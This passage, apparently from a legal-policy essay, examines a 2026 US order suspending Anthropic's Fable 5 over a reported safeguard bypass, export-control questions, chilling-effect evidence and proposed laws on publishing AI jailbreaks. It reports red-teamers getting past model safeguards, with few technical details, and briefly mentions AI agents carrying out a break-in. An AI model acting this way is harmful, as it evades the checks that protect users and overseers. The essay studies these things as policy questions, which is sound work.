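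Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick justified the order in his letter by citing a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, that this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and he acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter.

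Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the bypass narrow and said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. After further tests, completed by 30 June, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that all eight it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. These results bear directly on whether the order protected anyone, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the outcome.

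Moussouris sided with Anthropic after the company showed her the Amazon paper. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote, arguing that defenders need the capabilities the paper described (Ma, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, 2026). In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), she said the researchers had tested known flaws and code with deliberately inserted flaws, and had discussed no new vulnerabilities in real software. But she also said they were trying to bypass the safeguards, so her objection to the word "jailbreak" seems to be that the result was harmless, not that the safeguards worked.

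Britain's AI Security Institute had separately bypassed the safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that, according to the institute's red-team leader, testers obtained malicious answers to single questions within hours and after two more days could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that every reported bypass of Fable 5 was minor, though nobody has shown that the institute's work prompted the American order.

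Kessler said the Commerce Department's assessments came from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Yet Anthropic says the center's researchers examined both its original and its improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If both accounts are right, the dispute was mainly about how much safeguard failure to tolerate in a model with unusual hacking ability. The government does not appear to have published an assessment that would settle it.

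Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, with a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

### Was access to the model an export?

Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person in the world. BIS had also advised since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer never receives the software or its source code. A person who uses Fable 5 through a website receives answers, but the company's servers keep the model's weights, which are the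 numbers that determine how it behaves.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have invoked the exclusion for published software, because the model was widely available. This seems a weak argument, since the company never released the weights and users could not pass the model on. But it exposes a difficulty for the government, because if letting one foreigner use a chatbot releases the model to him, offering it to the whole public starts to look like publication.

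Commerce could argue that foreign companies might train their own models on Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review replies that, under the regulations, giving a finished program to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer might reconstruct the source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and no court appears to have decided whether it was lawful.

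### What it means for people who report flaws

The directive restricted who could use the models but did not stop Amazon or anyone else from publishing the finding. No researcher appears to have faced charges for reporting it. Foreign researchers could still read about the fault but could not test the model. The research exclusion would not have helped them, because it does not cover controlled technology needed as an input to research. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the weights could even bar some of the Anthropic researchers needed to fix the problem.

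The larger risk for someone who reports a flaw is losing control of what happens next. She may want the flaw repaired, but the government may instead take the product away from its users, including defenders. A hobbyist's email would be unlikely to have the same effect as a report from Amazon, which was an investor in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote in a post on X, reported by Fortune, that AI developers might also become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government.

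Anthropic responded by opening a programme through which researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, so officials will probably hear of any serious fault that a researcher reports to the company.

The company also proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. A common scale would help researchers predict the response. However, a technique already available online would score higher on ease of discovery, so publishing a jailbreak could increase its official severity. Export law, by contrast, treats publication as a reason to remove control.

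Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that the government could treat a model's dangerous answers as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone develop a cyberweapon. This would affect researchers more directly, because a red-teamer who privately sent a log of those answers to a foreign colleague might need a licence. Posting the whole log publicly could take it outside the export rules, which would give researchers a bad incentive to publish dangerous material rather than share it privately. The June letter did not rely on this theory.

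### The position since November 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list. The rule exempted published weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), and BIS thought no existing model was yet powerful enough to be covered. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The control on weights remained until BIS removed it in a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, although many people had described the May 2025 announcement as a repeal.

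The new rule instead restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that give companies from China and some other countries remote access to large amounts of computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has authority for the whole rule, because a bill to extend export law to remote access has not passed. The rule does not restrict publishing research about AI models.

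Model weights therefore no longer have a specific listing, but Commerce can still require a licence because of a particular user or use. A June executive order asks developers to share new models voluntarily with the government before release. According to S&P Global, Kessler indicated in his July testimony that BIS could restrict the models of companies that don't. The controls on technology for developing intrusion software also remain, with their exceptions for vulnerability reports. Most other information about how an AI safeguard fails can go to most countries without a licence. Commerce could quickly restrict private sharing of such information by letter, but to restrict open publication it would first have to get round or amend its exclusion for published information.

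## How far legal risk deters researchers and journalists

Nobody appears to have faced charges for reporting the fault in Fable 5, and prosecutions of good-faith researchers are also rare under hacking, copyright and secrecy law. Press groups, researchers and some judges argue that vague criminal laws still deter useful work, because people give up lawful speech when they fear an investigation or a mistaken conviction. If this chilling effect is large, a ban on sharing dual-use capability information could stop a lot of safety research even if nobody is convicted. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the papers that people decided not to write.

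### Schauer's account

The legal scholar Schauer (1978) gives the classic account of how legal risk deters lawful speech in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*. He was concerned that people keep quiet even when their speech would be lawful, because courts make mistakes, defending a case is expensive even for the winner, and nobody can be sure beforehand where a judge or jury will draw the line. He did not object to a law discouraging what it validly prohibits.

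Suppose a law bans videos made to help thieves, and a locksmith makes one for lock owners. He has broken no law, but he can't prove his intent, and jurors who have had bicycles stolen may be less willing to believe him.

Schauer then explained why he thought it worse for a court to punish lawful speech than to let some unlawful speech go unpunished. The rules should therefore leave a margin of protection around lawful speech, in his view, even though some guilty people will benefit. Requiring proof of the speaker's state of mind is one way to create that margin. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to threats in *Counterman*, and Judge Gregory applied it to bomb-making lessons in his *Arthur* dissent.

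*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) notes that Schauer admitted the assumptions about human behaviour behind the chilling-effect argument were "most likely unprovable". Penney also quotes Leslie Kendrick, another legal scholar, who observes that choosing an intent requirement as the remedy involves a further guess about how speakers would behave under the new rule. This gap is serious because even good evidence that researchers are frightened would not show that a purpose standard reassures them more than a knowledge standard does.

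### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher has written a paper about a safeguard failure, and publishing it is worth $3,000 to her. The law punishes only people who want to help criminals. She doesn't, and every court would see that, so her chance of conviction is zero. But the paper has a 3 per cent chance of leading to a criminal investigation, which would cost her $150,000 in legal fees and lost work even if she is never charged.

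With a 3 per cent chance of an investigation that would cost her $150,000, her expected cost is $4,500. That is more than the paper is worth to her, so she drops it, even though nobody could have convicted her. An exemption that cuts the chance of an investigation to 0.5 per cent lowers her expected cost to $750, so she publishes.

| Her situation | Chance of investigation | Expected cost | Does she publish? |
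|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose requirement, decided at trial | 3% | $4,500 | No |
| Exemption that investigators can check early | 0.5% | $750 | Yes |
| The same exemption, but meeting its conditions costs her $2,500 | 0.5% | $3,250 | No |
| Purpose requirement, but her university covers all but $30,000 of the cost | 3% | $900 | Yes |

The purpose requirement guarantees the researcher an acquittal, but she fears the investigation. A stricter mental element would help her only if it made the police less likely to open a case. It might, because they have less reason to pursue someone they can't convict. But they often have to investigate to find out a person's purpose. If the law instead exempts anyone who gave the developer 90 days' notice, an officer can check the date of an email before going any further. A "good faith" exemption would have much less of this advantage, because the police would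 have to investigate good faith too.

The example also counts only the author's own costs and benefits. If the paper would save other people $100,000 in losses, it is worth publishing in every row of the table, but she doesn't receive that money and has no reason to count it. This is the best argument for worrying about deterrence. The 3 per cent figure is the example's weak point. With these costs, she publishes whenever she estimates the chance of an investigation at below 2 per cent, even if her estimate is badly wrong.

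### What security researchers report

The most detailed figures come from *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, a 2017 University of California, San Diego study by Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues. They collected the data because opponents of a copyright exemption for security research had complained that the evidence of a chilling effect was all anecdotal.

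The study first tested whether a researcher could remove the legal risk by asking permission. Two academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 makers of consumer electronics and software, asking to test a named product. Fifteen companies agreed, five refused, and most of the rest never replied or let the conversation lapse. Only two of the fifteen set no conditions, and four wanted editorial control over the published report. Excluding exchanges that the team cut short and companies that might never have seen the request, the academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and the independent researchers from 2 of 20.

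These results show how hard it is to get protection in advance. They don't show how dangerous it is to work without it, because an unanswered email is not a threat to sue. The team's trouble recruiting researchers is perhaps better evidence of deterrence. Three other researchers agreed to send the letters and then withdrew, and the team reports that two researchers feared retribution from companies they dealt with or took funding from.

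The team also surveyed people who had posted to security mailing lists. It invited 1,369 of them and got 110 usable replies.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Had feared legal action over their research | 49.1% |
| Had decided against studying a target because of legal concerns | Over 38% |
| Had received a legal threat | 22% |
| Had been a defendant in court | Under 2% (two people) |

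Just over half of those who had feared legal action, or about a quarter of the whole sample, said it had made them change or abandon a project. To avoid leading respondents, the team mixed the question about legal concerns with four about more ordinary obstacles, such as a lack of time or data. Respondents were one and a half times as likely to agree strongly about legal concerns as about the average ordinary obstacle. But the most common answer on legal concerns was strong disagreement, so legal risk seems to concern some researchers greatly and others not at all.

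One respondent said they "sat on a vuln for a decade", another said they destroyed their notes, and a third said they passed the data anonymously to a journalist. Threats sometimes had the opposite effect, and one person published because a company had tried to frighten them into silence.

The 38 per cent who had dropped work are a share of the survey's respondents, and the figure can't be generalised to all security researchers. Only 8 per cent of the people invited gave usable answers, and those with a grievance had more reason to reply, which could inflate the figure. The mailing list also missed people whom legal risk had kept out of the field altogether, which could lower it. The answers were not entirely consistent either, since a quarter of the people who said they had never feared legal action also said that legal concerns had made them give up a target. Much of the pressure respondents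 described came from companies, over matters such as licence terms. The survey can't show whether a criminal ban would deter researchers more, because a company can't withdraw the charge, or less, because a prosecutor has no product's reputation to protect.

Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes an interview study in which researchers were often unsure what the law allowed. Some reported flaws through intermediaries, and some withheld publication. They held back partly to protect third parties and their own reputations, so some of the silence that looks like a chilling effect is ordinary good judgement and would continue under any law.

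### What people did after the surveillance disclosures

People tend to express more concern about privacy than they act on, so Penney's 2016 study has the advantage of measuring what people read instead of what they say about themselves. It compared how often people read certain Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaked documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The sample consisted of 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism, including "car bomb" and "Taliban", according to The Washington Times (2016).

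Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that traffic to the articles fell by nearly 30 per cent, and by more for the subjects people considered most sensitive. Penney also found a lasting change in the trend. He describes an earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker that found a smaller effect of the same kind, a 5 per cent fall in Google searches for sensitive terms.

Behaviour changed in these studies, but it is hard to know why because other things were happening around the same time. Penney dealt with this by using other articles as comparison groups, and had to allow for wars, which lead people to read about the groups fighting in them. His result is good evidence that surveillance discouraged some reading, but it doesn't show the readers' motives. Some may have feared prosecution, while others may have just disliked the idea of being watched.

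Reading Wikipedia also differs from reporting a vulnerability. A casual reader loses little by skipping an article about car bombs. A researcher who has spent six months on a paper has much more reason to take a risk, but is also far easier to identify. Still, Wikipedia readers changed their behaviour although almost none of them could have faced charges for what they read, which shows that fear of prosecution can deter people even without a realistic chance of conviction.

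Bedi's experiment on writing had a different result. It tested how people's restaurant reviews changed under a social media rule against certain speech, and varied how broad the rule was. The rule had little or no effect on what the reviews said, and at most slightly altered their style or tone. This is a reason not to assume that every vague rule silences people. But people don't risk prison by writing a restaurant review, and the content of reviews can't show how many people decided not to write one.

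### Journalists and their sources

Most of the research on writers and reporters also concerns surveillance. In a 2013 survey by PEN American Center, a writers' organisation, 28 per cent of respondents said they had curtailed or avoided some online activity because they feared surveillance. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, cites the survey among a growing number of studies, including one by Wahl-Jorgensen, Bennett and Cable that documents such effects on journalists. The PEN figure has the usual weakness of relying on stated fear, and "curtailed or avoided" could mean anything from dropping an investigation to leaving a social network.

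There is even less evidence about sources, because someone who decides not to contact a reporter leaves no record. Hannah Natanson's lawyers claimed that the FBI's search had reduced her contact with sources. This is plausible, but they represented one side in a court case, and their claim can't show how many sources the secrecy laws had deterred before the search.

In his 2022 article, Penney argues that lawyers have focused too much on fear of punishment and too little on the pressure to conform. In his theory, the more personal a threat is, the more it deters. The San Diego survey fits this reasonably well. Half of the respondents who had received a legal threat agreed strongly that legal concerns had made them give up a target, compared with nearly a quarter of the whole sample. That is only about a dozen people, and researchers who choose risky targets may attract more threats. If Penney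 is right, a solicitor's letter or a police visit deters researchers more than a statute they have never read.

### AI researchers

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how far legal risk deters people who test AI systems. The nearest evidence is still the informal discussions that Longpre and his co-authors reported in 2024 in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*. In a talk on the paper, Longpre said that researchers without connections at the leading companies feared breaching terms of service, losing their accounts and hurting their chances of a job there. These are not criminal penalties, and a better-drafted criminal law would not remove them.

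More recent work on AI testing mostly proposes remedies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practice. That recommendation may be sensible, but it does not measure how far legal risk deters researchers. Sunoo Park has been recruiting people for interviews about legal risk under American and British law. Her call for volunteers asks for good experiences as well as bad ones, which should make the results more useful than a collection of complaints. She does not appear to have published any results yet.

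### Are the fears exaggerated?

A sceptic can argue that the legal risk is small, since only two of the 110 security researchers were defendants and prosecutors have made little use of the 1982 Act's outsider clause or the offence in *Arthur*. disclose.io, which has no reason to play down the danger, says in *Security Research Threats* that dealing with a company that runs a good disclosure programme will "almost never" lead to legal action. The 3 per cent risk in the invented example is probably far too high for present conditions. If the risk were one in a thousand, the researcher's expected cost would be $150, and she would publish without an exemption.

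Kinsley (2020) argues in *Chill* that the theory of chilling effects rests on faulty assumptions about what speakers know and how readily they conform. Someone who has never heard of a law can't be deterred by it. For AI research, this would make the effect uneven rather than absent. A newspaper or university has lawyers who read new statutes and advise caution, while an anonymous hobbyist posting jailbreaks may not know that a ban exists. The ban would then mainly deter journalists and researchers at such institutions, who are the most likely to warn the developer before publishing.

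If researchers avoid anything that might get them charged, there will be few charges even under a harsh law, so the rarity of prosecutions is only limited evidence that the law deters little research. Researchers can also get into trouble without being prosecuted, as Rizwaan Sabir did in Nottingham. There is more reason to doubt how large the deterrent effect is. The San Diego survey is strong evidence that some researchers have dropped useful work for legal reasons, but it doesn't show how much AI research a new criminal ban would stop. Some deterrence is also desirable, since a ban is meant to discourage crime. Penney's 2022 article cites an experiment by Stoycheff and colleagues in which online surveillance made people less inclined to break the law.

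American courts have been reluctant to act on fear alone. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a challenge to army surveillance, the Supreme Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific harm or threat of harm, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) it dismissed similar fears as too speculative. A person who faces a credible threat of prosecution can challenge a criminal law before being charged, but that threat is harder to show when prosecutions are rare.

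The European Court of Human Rights has been more receptive. *Akçam v. Turkey* (2011), cited in a Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025) factsheet on the chilling effect, concerned a historian who wrote about the Armenian genocide. Turkish prosecutors had investigated him for insulting the nation but decided not to charge him. The court still found that the risk of further investigations interfered with his freedom of expression, and that the law was too vague for him to know what he could safely write. Turkey had argued that prosecutors now needed the justice minister's permission to open such cases, but the judges did not think this protected him enough, because a later government could change the policy.

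## Applying the standards to AI disclosures and current proposals

No general criminal ban on sharing AI information appears to be in force, so predictions about how one would treat researchers have to rely on proposals and older laws. Most of the proposals are about building dangerous systems. Some would also restrict research, and others would change what happens after a researcher reports a finding.

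### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher examine two ways for the American government to slow dangerous AI. Under approval regulation, a developer would need a licence to train or release a powerful model. Under research classification, certain agencies would decide which kinds of AI research are secret, and publishing that research would carry much the same consequences as publishing other classified information. The worry behind classification is mainly about algorithmic advances that help people build more capable models, which Mark and Scher compare to nuclear science.

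They call both policies sound but expect classification to conflict with the First Amendment. They think a court would protect AI research at a university, since courts have long protected academic freedom, and would probably protect it at a company too, though perhaps less strongly. Training algorithms are text that engineers write, read and argue about, much like Bernstein's encryption code. They think model weights probably get no protection, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers are instructions for a machine, not a person.

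If the First Amendment protects the research, an order not to publish it is a classic prior restraint. The government would then have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety, much as Justice Stewart required in the Pentagon Papers case. The scheme might therefore depend on convincing a judge that misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend, poses such a threat. Mark and Scher think a licence requirement for releasing models would be easier to defend, because courts would probably treat it as an administrative prior restraint and allow it.

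That test applies differently to the red-teamer, the safety researcher and the journalist from the first section. The red-teamer's jailbreak poses an immediate threat because it works on the day she publishes it, but the threat is not irreparable because the company can usually repair the safeguard. The safety researcher's results concern a harm that could be irreparable, but it is not immediate because a reader would still need materials, skill and months of work. The journalist mostly tells the public what a company knew, and any resulting crime would be several steps away. But a frightened judge may not require every part of the test to be met, as the *Progressive* injunction showed.

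To prosecute someone for revealing a secret, the government may also have to confirm or reveal more of it in court, so agencies often discipline leakers quietly instead. Mark and Scher note that prosecutions over nuclear Restricted Data are especially rare. Even when Ben-Ami Kadish was found to have shared such data with an Israeli agent, prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than under the Atomic Energy Act. Quiet discipline only works on people with a job or a clearance to lose, so against an independent researcher the government would have to choose between an injunction, a prosecution and doing nothing.

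Most of this analysis would not apply to a criminal ban with no clearance step, because punishment after publication is not a prior restraint. The researcher could still argue that the ban violated the First Amendment, but she would lose the heavy presumption in her favour, and her case would depend much more on what the prosecution had to prove about her state of mind.

### A treaty that would stop some research

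Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they go further than secrecy and propose that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and use legal prohibitions and verification to stop "dangerous AI research". They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

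In their summary, research counts as dangerous if it advances toward artificial superintelligence or "endangers the agreement's verifiability". That definition applies regardless of the researcher's purpose. Some safety work could meet it, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also tends to make it more capable.

The words about verifiability are more awkward for red-teamers. Suppose inspectors rely on a device that reports how hard a computer chip is working, and a researcher discovers how to fool it. Publishing her method would endanger verification, but so would leaving the fault unfixed, because a government that wanted to cheat could find it. Countries that signed such a treaty would badly need people to attack its monitoring equipment, and would have to give them a lawful way to report what they found.

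### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions.

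The bill does not appear to make publishing information a crime. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill prohibits developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing the banned systems. A red-teamer who posts a prompt is not distributing a system, but a safety researcher who posts a modified model so that others can check his results is. He may also have developed a banned system if his changes gave the model a banned capability, which could easily happen in worst-case testing.

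*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, mentions neither publication nor a research exemption. Later accounts of the bill don't mention an exemption for research either, so it is unclear whether the full text contains one.

Accounts of the mental state required for the offence are hard to reconcile. Tom's Guide says that the 20-year maximum applies to certain company decision-makers and "unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly violate the law. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, applies the penalty to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the limits, and attempting a crime normally requires intending to commit it. If recklessness is enough, an independent researcher who kept training a model despite suspecting that it might gain a banned capability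 would have to argue that the risk was justified. She might also be more exposed to the penalty than a junior engineer at an AI company, who is neither a decision-maker nor unaffiliated.

The bill's sponsors compare its penalty to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act also punishes people who merely pass on nuclear data, but no one has described a similar provision in the bill.

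Still, if the capacity to help with biological weapons makes a system illegal under the bill, a safety researcher who reports that capacity in a commercial model is in effect accusing its maker of a serious offence. Such findings might be common. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Companies would have a strong reason to keep outsiders from testing their models and to try to identify any employee who leaked internal test results.

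### What state laws leave out

State laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) barely mention outside researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* explains that they regulate a handful of very large developers, which New York and Massachusetts define as those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Several measures use the words "good faith", but only for developers' own statements or for employees who report wrongdoing. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research from developers' duties. It has no equivalent exemption for independent researchers, though hardly any individual would be big enough to need one.

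The laws could indirectly make research harder. They generally require developers to plan for catastrophic risks, and most list cyberattacks among them. In California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York, the category covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A Michigan bill would include attacks that are only "assisted by a foundation model", with a threshold of 100 casualties. Ordinary security tests fall far below these thresholds. But a developer usually can't tell from a request whether the user has permission to test the target, so the easiest way to reduce the risk is to refuse anything that looks like hacking.

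disclose.io says plainly that this last step is its own inference, and that companies refused such requests before the laws existed. The refusals do get in the way of defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its staff's first attempts at analysis. They ended up using an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, on their own machines.

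disclose.io wants each law to say that developers need not block or watch people who use a model for honest security testing that they have permission to do. It concedes that the laws already leave developers free in this way. The sentence would give a company's lawyers something to cite when an auditor asked why the model answers such requests. It would help someone who uses a model to test a client's network, but not someone who attacks the model itself without the developer's permission, and it would do nothing for a journalist.

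### Four people and six tests

Suppose a legislature ignores all this and makes it a crime to share AI information that could help people commit serious violence. The red-teamer told the company about the safeguard failure and waited 90 days before publishing. The safety researcher published his model's scores and described his method, but did not publish the model's answers. The journalist published the leaked test report in full. All three posted their work publicly, and none has heard from anyone planning a crime.

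An impostor finds the same failure as the red-teamer and posts an almost identical account on the same day. He hopes someone will use it to hurt people, but he tells no one and labels the post "for research purposes only".

The table shows how each would probably fare under six versions of the law. The research-defence and tester-list versions assume an offence like Britain's section 58, where knowing what the material contains is enough to convict unless the accused has the defence or is on the list.

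| Test | Red-teamer | Safety researcher | Journalist | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad tendency | Guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Reason to believe someone could misuse it | Guilty | Guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Knowledge of a recipient's plan | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Purpose of helping crime | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty, if prosecutors can prove it |
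| Research defence | Uncertain | Probably acquitted | Guilty, unless the defence covers journalism | Might be acquitted |
| Authorised-tester list | Guilty unless listed | Guilty unless listed | Guilty | Guilty unless listed |

**Bad tendency.** The red-teamer and the impostor wrote nearly the same words, so a test based only on the words has to treat them alike. The safety researcher would probably be convicted, which is more surprising because he published only scores and a method. But a criminal could learn which model to use from a table showing that one gives much better biological advice than its rivals. A court applying this test would not have to weigh that risk against the table's value to regulators.

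The **reason to believe** standard is hardest on the people who understand the danger best. The red-teamer has thought carefully about how people might misuse her findings, and her paper may well have a section on this that the prosecutor can read to the jury. The journalist can say that she didn't follow the technical parts, though this won't help her much if the company marked the report as hazardous. The safety researcher would have a decent defence if the law required reason to believe that someone *will* use the information for violence, just as the Atomic Energy Act requires reason to believe that information will be used to harm the country.

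**Knowledge of a recipient's plan.** Under this standard, the only person who wants a crime to happen escapes liability, because he posted to the whole world and has no particular criminal in mind. The teacher in *Arthur*, by contrast, knew what his pupil said he was planning. The red-teamer could lose her protection by answering a stranger who has told her his plans. The impostor gives no address, so nobody can tell him theirs. A law that uses this standard needs a separate purpose offence, and Congress included one in the bomb-making statute.

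In theory, the purpose standard reaches the right result for all four people, but purpose is hard to prove because the impostor's text looks like the red-teamer's. The impostor's failure to warn the company is weak evidence, since many harmless hobbyists don't warn companies either.

Investigators who look for signs of bad purpose can end up with more innocent suspects than malicious ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 well-meaning people and 10 malicious ones post safeguard failures in one year. If 8 of the malicious people and 2 per cent of the well-meaning ones show the signs, investigators will have 28 suspects, 20 of them innocent. Courts should acquit most of the 20, but only after the expense and fear of an investigation. If the signs include hostility to AI companies, the innocent share will be larger still, because many safety researchers are openly hostile to those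 companies.

A purpose offence must also specify which purpose is criminal. The journalist may want to damage the company, which could be enough to convict her under a law against sharing information "with intent to cause harm", but not under one that requires a purpose of helping someone commit violence.

**A research defence.** The red-teamer works alone, so a court might not accept that she was doing "academic research". The journalist would be safe under Britain's wording, which also lists journalism, but not under a defence limited to research. The impostor would qualify if the defence only requires that he did research, because he tested the model systematically and reported the results accurately. If it depends on whether he wanted to learn or inform, the jury has to guess at his purpose. So the defence does not avoid the problem of proving motive, and it makes the problem worse for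 the honest researcher if the accused has the burden of proof.

With an **authorised-tester list**, nobody has to guess at motives, but every well-meaning person in the example is guilty unless officials approved them beforehand. Ministers might list the safety researcher, but they are very unlikely to list a journalist so that she can publish leaks. A list suits Britain's scheme for testing image models because the test itself creates illegal material. Under a ban on sharing AI information, the feared harm comes from publication, and permission to test a model doesn't cover sharing the results. An impostor with a job at an approved company could also get on the list.

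### Harm without malice

The purpose standard does best in the table, but the red-teamer's account helps a criminal as much as the impostor's does. It may do more damage, because more people will trust and read a careful author. If 99 in every 100 dangerous disclosures come from people who mean well, a purpose offence can prevent at most one in 100, however well the police enforce it.

Well-meaning people also misjudge risks, and a single publication is enough to make dangerous information public. Suppose 20 researchers independently discover a technique that should stay secret, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmless and publishing it. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 64 per cent. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

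A purpose standard does nothing to prevent such mistakes, but a tougher criminal standard wouldn't necessarily prevent them either. A researcher who honestly thinks his technique is harmless is not reckless, because he isn't aware of the risk. To punish him, the law would have to use a "reason to believe" test or drop the mental element, and most red-teamers would then be guilty too. Other measures can reduce the harm, but each works only for some kinds of disclosure.

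A legislature could keep a purpose standard for most AI information and apply a stricter one to a small class, such as detailed and unpublished help with weapons that could kill thousands. Volokh would make a similar exception for extraordinary harm. Keeping that class narrow would also improve the law's chances in court, since Mark and Scher expect that whether research restrictions survive will depend on how specific they are.

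This works fairly well for biology. The safety researcher's scores would fall outside the class and his log of the model's answers inside it, which seems right. It works badly for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak contains no weapons information. The same phrasing might get a rude poem out of this year's model and a dangerous protocol out of next year's, so a legislature could hardly list it in advance. Officials would also struggle to describe the class, because a public list precise enough to guide researchers would also tell criminals what to look for.

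**Staged disclosure.** The law could instead require people to tell the developer or a regulator before they publish. California already lets members of the public report critical AI safety incidents to the state. Requiring notice first is a good rule for a flaw in a hosted chatbot, and many red-teamers follow something like it voluntarily. It helps less with an open-weight model, since people who downloaded the faulty version can keep it whatever the developer does.

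Staging works poorly for the journalist. If she gives the company 90 days' notice of a leaked report, it has 90 days to find her source and ask a court to stop her. Reporters usually ask for comment before they publish, but they allow only hours or days for a reply. A staging rule could reasonably apply to the technical details in the report, but not to the news that the company's tests had failed. The delay should also end on a fixed date, because the rule becomes a prior restraint if the developer or regulator can keep extending it.

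Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, discussed in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, describes staged access to a model, in which developers would let "verified organizations and developers" use its ability to find software flaws before anyone else could. This gives defenders a head start without restricting speech. However, independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them would wait longest, so disclose.io asks companies to define "vetted" and let individuals qualify.

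**Civil duties.** Replacing prison with fines or lawsuits may not be gentler on researchers. In the San Diego survey, much of the pressure on them came from companies rather than prosecutors, and in a civil case the other side usually needs to prove only that its claim is more likely true than not. A civil duty on people who publish could easily deter researchers while having little effect on an anonymous impostor with no money.

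Civil duties make much more sense for developers, and the states have placed them there. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once, whereas a bicycle lock maker cannot do the same for locks it has already sold. When the fix works, the published jailbreak stops being useful, regardless of who wrote it or why. For hosted models, this seems to be the best answer to harm caused without malice. It does not help with open-weight models or facts about biology, and if lawmakers write the duty carelessly, developers may meet it by refusing security researchers' requests.

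### A model clause

The clause below is only an illustration. No legislature or campaign group has proposed it.

> (1) A person commits an offence by sharing information on how to obtain an AI system's help with a serious violent crime, if the person's purpose is for someone to commit such a crime.
>
> (2) A person who publishes the information does not commit the offence if the person reported it to the system's developer or the safety regulator at least 90 days earlier, and the published version omits any instructions the system gave for committing the crime.
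>
> (3) The prosecution must prove the purpose beyond reasonable doubt. It may not do so solely from the content or likely effects of the information, the person's awareness that others might misuse it, or the person's opinions about AI, its developers or public policy, or from any combination of these.

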